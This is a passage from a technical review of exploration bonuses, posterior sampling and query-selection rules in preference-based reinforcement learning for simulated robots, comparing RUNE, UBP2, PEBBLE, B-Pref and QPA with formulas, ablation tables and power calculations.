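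The bonuses differ in how they handle randomness. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) studies a small environment containing a display with random output. An agent rewarded for surprising observations prefers to keep the display running, because each new output is surprising, although the agent learns nothing from it. A prediction-error bonus has this problem because no network can predict random output. Disagreement between several dynamics models is less affected, because with enough data the models all learn the same average outcome and stop disagreeing, even if they still predict individual outputs badly. The reward ensemble handles noise in the teacher's answers similarly, provided that it has many answers about the same behaviour.

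*SENIOR* (2025) combines the two approaches by giving a bonus to states that are both unfamiliar and preferred by humans. This steers the robot away from novel behaviour that the teacher dislikes, but the robot could also miss behaviour that the reward model underrates.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* uses a method called REC, which has a much stronger version of RUNE's bonus. At each step, REC draws a number from a normal distribution with mean zero and the ensemble's standard deviation, and adds the number's absolute value to the reward. On average this adds 0.8 times the standard deviation. In the example above, the average bonus is about 0.195, sixteen times RUNE's starting bonus, and the formula includes no decay. REC also penalises the ensemble when its average standard deviation differs from a fixed target, which prevents the members from becoming identical. The average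 bonus therefore doesn't fade as answers accumulate. In episodes of fixed length, a lasting bonus need not harm the final policy if the standard deviation ends up nearly the same everywhere.

REC is one of the few tests of a reward-uncertainty bonus outside robot arms. On a simulated walker with 1,000 preferences and three seeds, the baseline scored 719. A loss that accounts for the ensemble's uncertainty raised this to 777.5 ± 66.2, and adding the bonus raised it to 829.4 ± 55.5, a gain of less than one standard deviation of either result. On a simulated drone, the full method reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained on a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for the baseline, but that gap also reflects the new loss and the resetting of bad ensemble members. A third of REC's queries are random, a third are chosen by ensemble disagreement, and a third pair recent behaviour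 with older behaviour, so the experiments do not show how well the bonus would work with random queries alone.

### Acting on one sampled reward

Posterior sampling explores without a bonus. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, draws one, and acts as if it were true. The agent tries many behaviours when the distribution is wide, because different draws lead to different policies, and follows nearly the same policy on every draw when it is narrow. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, class this as probability matching, because the agent takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best.

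*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to comparisons. Its algorithm keeps one distribution over the reward of each state and action, and another over the environment's dynamics, the probability that each action leads to each next state. In every round, it draws two sets of rewards and dynamics, computes the best policy for each set, and runs both policies. The teacher then compares the two trajectories, and the algorithm updates both distributions. The algorithm therefore explores and chooses its query in the same step. If the two draws lead to different policies, the teacher's answer helps decide between them.

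For example, suppose one sampled reward function makes a robot hop and the other makes it walk. The teacher then compares hopping with walking, which determines what the robot should do. RUNE's bonus would instead make the robot hop somewhat more often, and the query rule would later have to select a clip of the hopping. Posterior sampling also has no bonus weight to tune, and constant offsets between reward functions don't affect it as long as all episodes are equally long.

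Novoseller and colleagues prove a bound on the algorithm's regret, the total reward it loses by not following the best policy from the beginning. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ time steps, the regret eventually grows no faster than

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

with high probability. Because of the square root, four times as many steps lead to only twice the regret, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the chance of preferring one trajectory grows in proportion to the difference in total reward, which is simpler than the Bradley-Terry formula.

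In simulations, the algorithm clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and came close to a version of posterior sampling that receives the true numerical rewards. Each result came from 100 runs, many more than in the deep-learning experiments, but the problems were tiny. One had six states and two actions, another had ten states and five actions, and the largest was a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with its position and speed each divided into ten levels. In the six-state problem, the algorithm usually did better with slightly noisy answers than with nearly perfect ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that more reliable answers made it harder for the algorithm to leave a safe strategy with a small reward.

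For a neural reward model, the obvious substitute is to draw one member of the ensemble and act on its rewards. *Ensemble Sampling* (2017) proposes this for simpler decision problems and shows that its regret approaches that of true posterior sampling as the number of members grows. A robot ensemble usually has only three members, so the agent could try only three versions of the reward. The larger difficulty is that each draw needs its own trained policy. Computing a new best policy is quick with six states but takes hours for a simulated robot. Lindner and colleagues' IDRL kept three policies in training for a related purpose and took about four times as long as ordinary training. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* halves the computation in its version by computing one new policy per episode and comparing it with the previous episode's policy. RUNE needs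 only one policy, which is probably the main practical reason to choose a bonus.

### Planning with three kinds of uncertainty

*UBP2* tackles the problem of first visits by computing uncertainty about steps the robot hasn't taken yet. It learns a dynamics model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Before each real action, it imagines many possible action sequences and scores each one:

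$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H\left(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right)$$

$H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead (7 or 11, depending on the task), and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The $\mu^r$ terms are the reward ensemble's average predictions, and $\mu^q$, the value ensemble's average, estimates the total reward after the last imagined step. The three $\sigma$ terms are the uncertainty of the reward, dynamics and value ensembles, weighted by the $\lambda$ terms. A sequence can therefore score well because its predicted reward is high or because the ensembles' predictions are uncertain.

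The planner searches for a good action sequence by drawing 512 candidates, keeping the 64 with the best scores, and drawing new candidates similar to those, for six rounds in total. The robot carries out only the first action of the result, and then the planner starts again. With a horizon of 7, this takes about 21,500 imagined steps for every real step, whereas an ordinary policy network needs one forward pass.

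Training adjusts the weights instead of following a fixed schedule. It raises a weight if the current policy leads to less uncertain actions than a slowly updated average of recent policies, and lowers it if the current policy leads to more uncertain ones. Planning stops when the feedback budget runs out, and a conventional policy, trained alongside the planner on the learned reward, takes over without any bonus. With the listed settings, this happens after roughly 100,000 to 520,000 of the million training steps. The bonus therefore applies only while the teacher can still answer queries about what the robot finds, whereas RUNE's bonus decays on a preset schedule.

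*UBP2* measures the uncertainty of the reward ensemble with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, so that noise that every member predicts doesn't count. For members that each predict a normal distribution with the same standard deviation $w$, one common form of the divergence is

$$-\log\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{4w^2}\right)\right]$$

With the earlier predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 as the means $\mu_i$, the divergence is 0.97 if each member predicts little noise ($w = 0.1$) and 0.11 if each predicts a lot ($w = 0.5$). The standard deviation of the means is 0.245 in both cases, so RUNE would give the same bonus. For the dynamics and value ensembles, *UBP2* uses ordinary disagreement and reports that this worked well enough.

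### An optimistic rule for queries

*UBP2* also selects queries optimistically. For each candidate pair, it computes every reward model's probability that the teacher prefers the first segment, and scores the pair by the mean of these probabilities plus their standard deviation. It then asks about the highest-scoring pairs from all the batches it has drawn. The stated aim is to ask about behaviour that is both promising and uncertain. Some made-up pairs show how the rule works when applied as its pseudocode describes:

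| Preference probabilities from three members | Score | Score if the two segments swap places |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.77 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The second pair scores higher than the third, although all three members already predict the second pair's answer with near certainty. Reversing the order of its two segments moves the pair to the bottom of the list. The score also doesn't measure how good a segment is in absolute terms, since a mediocre segment paired with a terrible one gets a probability close to 1. Once the reward models agree about most pairs, the rule will mostly select pairs with obvious answers.

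Even so, this rule did better than disagreement and entropy selection on the difficult tasks where *UBP2* compared them. This may be because the winning segments in these pairs often show the best behaviour so far, so the answers give the reward model a lot of information about that behaviour. The simulated teacher also never made a mistake, and the comparison covers only a few tasks. Without evidence from other methods, it's hard to say whether the rule would help a system that doesn't plan.

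### What UBP2 gained, and from which part

The experiments covered ten Meta-World tasks with 10 or 15 seeds each. The score is the interquartile mean of the success rate, averaged over a million training steps, so it depends on how early the agent learns as well as how well it finishes. *UBP2* averaged 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net, which trains its reward model according to how well the resulting value estimates perform. A version of the planner without uncertainty terms or optimistic queries scored 62.6%. Learning a dynamics model therefore accounts for only about 2 points of the lead over RUNE, and the uncertainty terms and queries together account for the other 13.5. The largest gap was on Drawer Open, where *UBP2* scored 77.7% and RUNE 35.9%, but RUNE did better on Coffee Button, with 90.4% to 86.2%.

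*UBP2* also reports what happens when some of the parts are missing, with five seeds per variant:

| Uncertainty terms used in planning | Optimistic queries | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, dynamics and value | Yes | 76.1% |
| Dynamics and value | Yes | 75.5% |
| Reward and dynamics | Yes | 74.3% |
| Reward and value | Yes | 69.8% |
| Value only | Yes | 72.5% |
| Dynamics only | Yes | 70.8% |
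| Reward only | Yes | 67.7% |
| Reward, dynamics and value | No | 69.3% |
| None | No | 62.6% |

Removing reward uncertainty, which RUNE's bonus depends on, lowered the score by only 0.6 points. On Door Open, removing it raised the score from 70.7% to 84.5%. Planning with reward uncertainty alone gave the lowest score of any variant that kept the optimistic queries. Uncertainty about the robot's own movements seems to matter more, which fits Liang and colleagues' finding that novelty bonuses unrelated to the reward also help.

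The variant in the second row still includes some reward uncertainty. Each member of the value ensemble trains on the rewards of its own reward model, so disagreement about rewards leads to disagreement about value. Dropping the reward term removes reward uncertainty only from the 7 or 11 steps the planner simulates directly. Most differences between the variants are also small compared with the variation between seeds. On Hammer, the standard errors are between 9 and 23 points.

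*UBP2* also tests whether its uncertainty terms can help the planner avoid risk, by subtracting them at evaluation time instead of adding them. Success fell from 86.2% to 51.0% on Coffee Button and from 77.7% to 30.8% on Drawer Open. The paper's explanation is that the uncertainty is a useful guide for exploring but a poor measure of risk. The drop may also occur because a successful attempt has to pass through states where the models are uncertain, such as when the gripper first pulls on the handle.

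The results are weaker outside these tasks. When the robot had to learn from camera images, the planner and its version without uncertainty did about equally well on a walking task, and both did worse than a method without planning on a running task. The theory behind *UBP2* shows that average regret per episode shrinks to zero, but it assumes that the true reward always differs from the estimate by at most a known multiple of the estimated uncertainty, and that the planner always finds the best sequence. Gleave and Irving found a weak correlation between disagreement and error, which gives some reason to doubt the first assumption for small ensembles of neural networks.

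These experiments are also a partial replication of RUNE, by a group with a competing method. Six of the ten tasks appear in the original RUNE paper, and they use the smaller query budgets from its results, such as 5,000 queries for Drawer Open and 2,000 for Door Open. RUNE scored 35.9% and 41.7% on those two tasks, where Liang and colleagues reported 99% and 100%. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the lower figures are averages over all of training and the higher ones are success rates at the end. But the experiments don't show whether the bonus improves PEBBLE, because they don't include PEBBLE without it. Other papers have also used RUNE as a baseline, including *RIME* (2024), which runs the public code to test a method for learning from noisy preferences. Li and colleagues ran RUNE with teachers whose mistakes depend on what the clips show. Both papers study how systems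 cope with wrong answers, which the original experiments didn't include.

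## Comparisons of active selection with uniform sampling

Unlike Liang and colleagues, several groups have directly compared active selection with uniform sampling, using programs as teachers. Active selection did better on some tasks, made no difference on others and sometimes did worse. Most of these results appear only as learning curves with a sentence or two of comment, so the size of the difference is often unclear.

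### The 2017 ablations

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to find out what it contributes. One variant kept the three reward models but chose queries at random. Another trained a single reward model and also chose queries at random, since selecting them by disagreement requires more than one model. The gap between these two variants comes from averaging three models, and the gap between the three-model variant and the full method comes from query selection. Each variant had 700 answers and five runs on the simulated robots, and 5,500 answers and three runs on Atari games.

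Christiano and colleagues write that in some tasks disagreement selection "actually impairs performance". They don't name the tasks or give scores, and they still used disagreement selection in their main experiments. A program answered the queries in these tests, so the harm can't come from people finding clips confusing. It might come from repetitive batches or from queries about behaviour that the policy no longer shows.

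The budget also made it hard to detect a benefit from the selection rule. With 700 answers, the full method nearly matched policies trained on the true reward on every robotics task. If uniform sampling also gets that close, scores have little room to rise but can still fall, so the test would detect harm from the rule more easily than benefit.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations on Atari games. Lee and colleagues report that Ibarz's group also saw little extra benefit from choosing uncertain pairs on simpler tasks.

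### PEBBLE and B-Pref

For PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues compared uniform sampling, disagreement selection and entropy selection on nine tasks, with ten runs for each rule. On Quadruped, with 1,400 queries, both active rules beat uniform sampling. On Walker and Cheetah, a simulated running robot, they did no better than uniform sampling with the same number of queries. The other six tasks used Meta-World's simulated robot arm. The three rules did about equally well at closing a drawer and opening a window, but the active rules generally did better at opening a door, pressing a button, sweeping an object into a hole and opening a drawer.

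Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to task difficulty, saying that active selection helps on complex tasks and makes little difference on simple ones. Query budgets are a rough measure of that difficulty. Sweeping and opening a drawer had budgets of 25,000 to 50,000 queries, while the other four arm tasks had 2,500 to 10,000. Those four include the door and button tasks, where active selection helped, and two tasks where it didn't, so difficulty measured this way explains only part of the pattern.

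Walker and Cheetah may seem simple partly because the query budget was larger than they needed. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) ran PEBBLE with only 500 queries. Its normalised return, averaged over training, was 0.86 on Cheetah and 0.74 on Walker but 0.56 on Quadruped. Quadruped had the most room for improvement, and it is the locomotion task on which the choice of selection rule mattered. With 50 or 100 queries, active selection might help on Walker and Cheetah too, although the reward models would then have little data for estimating uncertainty.

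B-Pref repeated the comparison on Quadruped with six rules, ten runs each, and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Disagreement and entropy again beat uniform sampling, and coverage did not. The replication is useful because the earlier result could have come from a few lucky runs. However, B-Pref ran this test on only one of its four tasks, where PEBBLE had already shown an advantage for active selection. The two papers also share several authors and much of their method.

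B-Pref's settings may also have favoured disagreement selection over uniform sampling, if they were tuned with disagreement selection. Lee and colleagues used it for every method in the main benchmark, and they tuned settings such as the learning rate separately for each task.

### Different papers, different defaults

Most later researchers have had to choose a selection rule without running a large comparison. Metcalf and colleagues used disagreement selection in all their experiments because it "reliably resulted in highest performing policies" among the rules in B-Pref. They give no scores for this claim, and it could refer to their own trials or to B-Pref's results. If it refers to their own trials, it is some evidence from a second group, though that group also used B-Pref's code.

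*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses uniform sampling. The method trains a robot for several teachers with different preferences, such as one who wants a simulated cheetah to run fast and another who wants it to save energy. Each teacher has a separate reward model, and the method produces a set of policies that strike different compromises between the teachers' preferences. Adikari and colleagues report that selecting pairs by entropy "yields only a modest gain" and that segment length mattered more than the selection rule.

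Two features of LEMUR would make any gain from active selection small. First, it uses 3,900 queries per teacher by default on the cheetah task, where 260 were enough for adequate policies. Second, according to its pseudocode, it draws every query from the buffer filled during pre-training, before the robot has learned anything about the task. That buffer doesn't contain the best recent behaviour, so active selection can't find it.

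Adikari and colleagues describe uniform sampling as standard in the field, but in Metcalf and colleagues' summary of the usual method, the program queries the most informative pairs.

| Paper | Tasks | Queries | Runs per rule | Result compared with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated robots | 700 | 5 | Disagreement worse on some tasks (robots and games taken together) |
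| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Atari games | 5,500 | 3 | As above |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, 2021 | Quadruped | 1,400 | 10 | Disagreement and entropy better |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, 2021 | Walker, Cheetah | 1,400 | 10 | No extra gain |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, 2021 | Drawer Close, Window Open | 2,500–10,000 | 10 | Little difference |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, 2021 | Door Open, Button Press | 2,500–10,000 | 10 | Disagreement and entropy generally better |
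| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, 2021 | Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000–50,000 | 10 | Disagreement and entropy generally better |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref, 2021 | Quadruped | 1,000 and 2,000 | 10 | Disagreement and entropy better, coverage no better |
| Adikari and colleagues, 2026 | Locomotion with several teachers | 3,900 per teacher by default | 5 | Entropy slightly better |

For the robot-arm tasks, the table gives the range of budgets that Lee and colleagues used on each task.

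Results with language models are similar. Gleave and Irving found no significant gain from active selection with reward ensembles, and Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found none with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The exception was Gemma-2B, a small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability during training on harmlessness. With one of the automated judges, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection and stayed level with active selection. The active rule took about 20 times as long per round of queries as random selection. It selects prompts on which the model's responses are uncertain, and then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. PEBBLE's entropy selection chooses pairs with the smallest predicted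 difference, so the result from Oh, Lee and colleagues is weak evidence about reward ensembles for robots.

The computation needed to choose queries matters when active selection improves only slightly on uniform sampling. For robots, scoring a pool of queries takes well under a second, so even a small improvement is probably worthwhile. But the saving in people's time may also be small. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 answers took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and that one Atari training run needed about $25 of computing. Halving the number of answers would have saved about $18 per run.

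### What ten runs can detect

Policies trained on learned rewards vary a lot from run to run. When Metcalf and colleagues tested PEBBLE on Quadruped with 500 queries, the normalised return averaged 0.56 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The table gives the true difference between active selection and uniform sampling needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, assuming both have this standard deviation.

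| Runs per rule | True difference in normalised return |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.28 |
| 70 | 0.10 |

With ten runs, the test would usually detect an active rule's advantage only if the rule added at least half of what PEBBLE earned. If the true advantage were 0.1, ten runs would detect it only about one time in six. Significant results would also exaggerate it, because the measured difference has to reach about 0.2 to be significant. So finding no extra gain on Walker or Cheetah is compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm, and a clear gain on Quadruped is probably larger than the true advantage.

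Ten runs are plenty to detect large effects. Metcalf and colleagues' own method trains part of the reward model to predict the next state, using every step in the buffer and not just the clips the teacher has compared. This raised the return on Quadruped from 0.56 to 1.1 with the same 500 queries. An active rule with an effect that large would be easy to see on any task with enough room for improvement.

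The choice of summary statistic can also hide a difference between active selection and uniform sampling. With ten runs, B-Pref's interquartile mean drops about two at each end. If uniform sampling fails completely in two of the ten runs but works well in the rest, the interquartile mean excludes both failures, and a selection rule that prevented them would appear to bring no benefit. The ordinary mean, which B-Pref also reports, includes the failures.

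### How the budget affects the comparison

A large budget can hide a difference because every rule ends up with enough answers, and PEBBLE's 1,400 queries were already enough to match training on the true reward on all three locomotion tasks. A small budget doesn't necessarily reveal the difference. Metcalf and colleagues' results for ordinary PEBBLE show how slowly the return can rise with the number of answers:

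| Task | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Cheetah | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

With 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 queries, the robot arm scored 0.37, 0.48 and 0.66 on pressing a button, and 0.15, 0.17 and 0.28 on sweeping.

If each answer to an actively chosen query improved the reward model as much as two answers to random queries, active selection with 50 queries should do about as well as uniform sampling with 100. Metcalf and colleagues' results include seven cases in which the budget doubles, and the return rises by between 0 and 0.18. Given the spread between runs in each case, ten runs per rule would be too few to detect any of these gains reliably. An active rule that halved the teacher's work could therefore look no better than uniform sampling in a test of the usual size.

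This calculation is rough, because Metcalf and colleagues chose their queries by disagreement, and uniform sampling might have a steeper or flatter curve. But it suggests that comparing returns at a fixed budget is an insensitive test. Counting how many queries each rule needs to reach a target return would be more informative, but it requires running each rule at many budgets, which multiplies the computation.

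### A problem on which uniform sampling fails

Experiments can't rule out a large advantage for active selection on tasks that nobody has tested, and it's easy to prove that such tasks can exist. Suppose there are $N$ possible queries, and $N-1$ of them are versions of the same question, such as whether walking is better than lying down. One answer settles all of those. The remaining query asks about something else, and the robot fails if it gets this wrong. Uniform sampling picks each query with equal probability, so the chance that it misses the decisive one in $T$ draws is

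$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^T \approx e^{-T/N}$$

For $N = 1{,}000$ and $T = 500$, the chance of a miss is about 61%. If the reward model has to guess after a miss, and half its guesses are wrong, the robot fails about 30% of the time after 500 answers. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 3,000 draws.

An active learner that recognises which questions it has settled needs only two queries, one of each kind. If the teacher makes mistakes 10% of the time, the learner can ask each question five times and take the majority answer, which is right 99% of the time. It then needs ten queries, regardless of $N$. Uniform sampling fails with any fixed budget if $N$ is large enough.

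The proof depends on the other queries being redundant. If none of the 1,000 answers could be predicted from the others, a learner that couldn't tell which query was decisive would have to try them one at a time. After 500 queries without repeats, it would still have missed the decisive one with probability 0.5, hardly better than the 0.61 for uniform sampling with replacement. Active selection gains a lot only when the reward models can already predict most of the answers.

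How often the decisive question comes up also matters. If the 1,000 queries concern 1,000 situations that the robot meets equally often, a wrong answer about one of them affects only that situation, and the average return barely changes. The failure is serious only if every attempt at the task depends on that one answer.

A counting argument gives a more general guarantee for active learning. Suppose a finite list of candidate reward functions includes the true one, and the teacher never errs. If at least a third of the remaining candidates predict each possible answer to a query, the answer eliminates at least a third of them. Starting from a million candidates, 34 such queries leave only the true one, because $10^6 \times (2/3)^{34}$ is about 1. Uniform sampling may use most of its queries on pairs where all the candidates agree, and those queries eliminate none of them.

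An ensemble of three neural networks doesn't meet these conditions, because training doesn't eliminate candidate reward functions and all three networks may be far from the true reward. Proofs for more realistic algorithms, such as the regret bound for *UBP2*, also need strong assumptions.

Disagreement selection, the rule that robot systems use, also has a smaller advantage than the ideal learner does, because it can only choose from a random pool. If the pool is ten times as large as the session, uniform sampling would query any given pair in the pool 10% of the time. Disagreement selection is more likely to query the decisive pair only if the ensemble ranks it in the top tenth more than 10% of the time. If the ensemble always ranks it there, the rule effectively has 5,000 draws instead of 500, and the chance of missing the pair falls from 0.61 to 0.007.

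If all three models share the same wrong belief and so never rank the decisive pair high enough to be selected, active selection will never query it, however large the budget. Uniform sampling eventually would. This is the reverse of the failure above, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is more common on robots. Mixing in some random queries, as the drone method REC does, removes the risk of never querying the pair, but doesn't make an early query likely. If a third of the 500 queries are random, those queries alone have an 85% chance of missing it.

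### Robot tasks with rare decisive moments

Tasks in which success always requires one rare event most closely match the setting of the proof. For example, a robot arm has to catch the handle before it can open a drawer, and most early clips show the arm moving through empty space. The reward models can quickly learn to rank those clips, but this does not necessarily teach them how to rank the first clip of a moving drawer. Unlocking a door and pushing an object into a hole have the same structure. Walking is different because almost every clip of a moving robot gives some information about which movements are good.

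PEBBLE's results fit this division only roughly. Active selection helped with opening a drawer, opening a door, pressing a button and sweeping, and it didn't help on Walker or Cheetah. But it made little difference in opening a window, which also requires the arm to find a handle, and it helped on Quadruped, which is a walking task. Perhaps useful steps are also rare events for a four-legged robot early in training.

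The query budgets for robot-arm tasks are so large that uniform sampling is unlikely to miss an event altogether. Suppose that one stored segment in 1,000 shows the drawer moving. Lee and colleagues asked 64 queries every 2,400 steps on the easier arm tasks. A session of 64 random pairs contains 128 segments, so it has a 12% chance of including the event, and the first query that shows it comes after about eight sessions on average, or 20,000 steps. If disagreement selection chooses from a pool of 640 pairs, the pool has a 72% chance of including the event. If it always selects the event when the pool includes it, the first such query comes after about 1.4 sessions on average, or 3,300 steps. A budget of 10,000 queries lasts 375,000 steps, so the extra delay from uniform sampling is less than 5% of that time.

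The delay could matter more than this suggests if the policy drifts away from the drawer while the reward model assigns too little reward to opening it. But once the policy learns that opening the drawer is rewarded, it will do so repeatedly, and clips of it will soon become common.

Experiments with human teachers use far fewer queries. Lee and colleagues used 50 answers from a person to teach a simulated hopper to do a backflip, and 200 to teach Quadruped to wave a front leg. In the cheetah experiment of Adikari and colleagues, each human teacher answered 200 queries. If one segment in 1,000 shows the start of a backflip, 200 random pairs have a 67% chance of containing no such segment. Choosing the 200 pairs with the most disagreement from a pool of 2,000 could reduce that chance to about 2%, provided that the reward models disagree about the flip.

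Every comparison in the table above used at least 700 queries, all answered by a program. Shin and colleagues tested with fewer queries, but on recorded behaviour. A test with a few hundred queries, on a task where a rare event is decisive and the policy gathers its own clips, would show whether the failure in the proof happens in practice.

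## Queries that lie far from what the current policy does

Uniform sampling and disagreement selection both draw on stored behaviour, much of which came from earlier versions of the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this mismatch between the queries and the current policy, which they call query-policy misalignment, is why carefully chosen queries often do little better than random ones. Suppose a robot has learned to walk, but most of a session's queries show the ways it used to fall over. The answers may make the reward model more accurate overall, but they do little to improve the robot's gait because it rarely falls any more.

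In one setup, PEBBLE draws its queries from the latest 100 trajectories, each a full episode. If it samples segments at random from a full store, there is only a 1% chance that both segments in a pair come from the ten most recent trajectories.

### A navigation test with eight queries

Hu and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a flat square. A point starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step, so the quickest route takes nine steps. In each query, a simulated teacher compares two five-step segments and prefers the one that stays closer to the goal. The teacher answers eight queries in total, one per session.

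Hu and colleagues ran PEBBLE with three ways of choosing query pairs: uniform sampling, disagreement selection, and random choice among recently collected segments. All three runs started with a randomly chosen pair. The researchers plotted the third to fifth queries over the region that the current policy was visiting. The uniform and disagreement queries mostly fell outside that region, and the run that used recent segments learned much faster. Its learned reward differed from the true one but penalised detours more strictly, so a closer match to the true reward doesn't explain the faster learning.

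This task is very easy, because a five-step segment covers more than half of the shortest route and nothing blocks the way. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested simulated robots, training Walker to walk and run and Cheetah to run. At each session, they measured how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried segments. This likelihood was low for PEBBLE's queries. Restricting queries to recent behaviour, with no other change, raised it and considerably improved the return.

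These tests support the claim that asking about old clips wastes answers. They don't fully explain why disagreement selection often only matches uniform sampling, because both rules use old clips. Disagreement selection may find more informative pairs but also more outdated ones, so that the two effects roughly cancel. Comparing the likelihood of its queries with that of uniform queries on the robot tasks would test this.

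### What the error bound covers

Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that the current policy $\pi$ visits. The Q-function $Q^\pi_r(s,a)$ is the total future reward that $\pi$ earns after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. SAC trains a network, $\hat Q$, to estimate this from the learned reward. The argument assumes that, averaged over $d^\pi$, the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ per step, and that the network differs from the exact Q-function of the learned reward by at most $\alpha$. Then

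$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left|Q^\pi_r - \hat Q\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

The network's own error contributes $\alpha$. The reward error contributes $\epsilon$ at the current step, $\gamma\epsilon$ at the next, $\gamma^2\epsilon$ at the one after, and so on, for a total of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 can contribute an error of up to 1 in the estimated value. Neither assumption covers behaviour outside $d^\pi$, which suggests that queries should be about behaviour inside it.

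Hu and colleagues present the bound as an intuition. Its proof treats the distribution of states as unchanged after one more step, which is true of steady walking but not of a short trip from a start to a goal. If $d^\pi$ discounts later steps, a similar argument gives the bound only for the value at the start of an episode. Comparisons also can't correct a constant offset in the learned reward, so $\epsilon$ can stay large even when that reward ranks every behaviour correctly.

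The bound's biggest limitation is that it only covers evaluating the current policy, not finding a better one. Suppose a robot crawls, earning 0.3 per step, and the reward model correctly gives crawling 0.3. Walking would earn 1, but the reward model gives it 0.1. Both $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ can be zero because the robot never walks, but training on this reward will keep it crawling.

### Asking only about recent behaviour

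Hu and colleagues' method, QPA (query-policy alignment), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

- It draws queries at random from the most recent trajectories, ten on most tasks. It uses a single reward model, so it can't measure disagreement at all.
- It takes half of each training batch for the policy from those recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer. If the buffer holds 200 trajectories, the latest ten make up 5% of the experience but about 52% of each batch. When the queries run out, QPA goes back to sampling the whole buffer evenly.
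- It cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each answered pair and trains the reward model on those, giving each the original answer.

The experiments covered six locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), which includes Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, and three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. A program answered every query without error. PEBBLE and SURF both used disagreement selection. SURF, a 2022 extension of PEBBLE, also trains on the reward model's own confident predictions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs. The first seven rows show return, and the rows for the arm tasks show success rate.

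| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
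| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 45 ± 78 | 79 ± 89 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 51% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 47% ± 43 | 65% ± 43 | 92% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% |

QPA had the highest mean of the three preference-based methods in all 15 settings that Hu and colleagues report, including the ones not shown here. On Walker with 100 queries, its lead over PEBBLE is more than four times the standard error of the difference. On the arm tasks, the lead is only 5 to 7 percentage points, with standard errors of about 19 to 27, so five runs are too few to distinguish the two methods. Hu and colleagues also used a larger recent store on the arm tasks, 30 or 60 trajectories, which makes QPA's queries more like PEBBLE's.

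The table shows the combined effect of all three changes. In an ablation on PEBBLE, recent queries improved the final results, and Hu and colleagues call the combination of recent queries and mixed replay indispensable. The shorter clips usually helped. The full method also beat PEBBLE in a small test on Cheetah with 100 answers from two people.

QPA samples queries uniformly from a small store of recent behavior, so its results suggest that where queries are drawn from can matter more than how they are scored, at least for locomotion with few queries. Disagreement could still help, since a program could use it to rank the recent pairs.

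### The test of sending queries to the whole buffer

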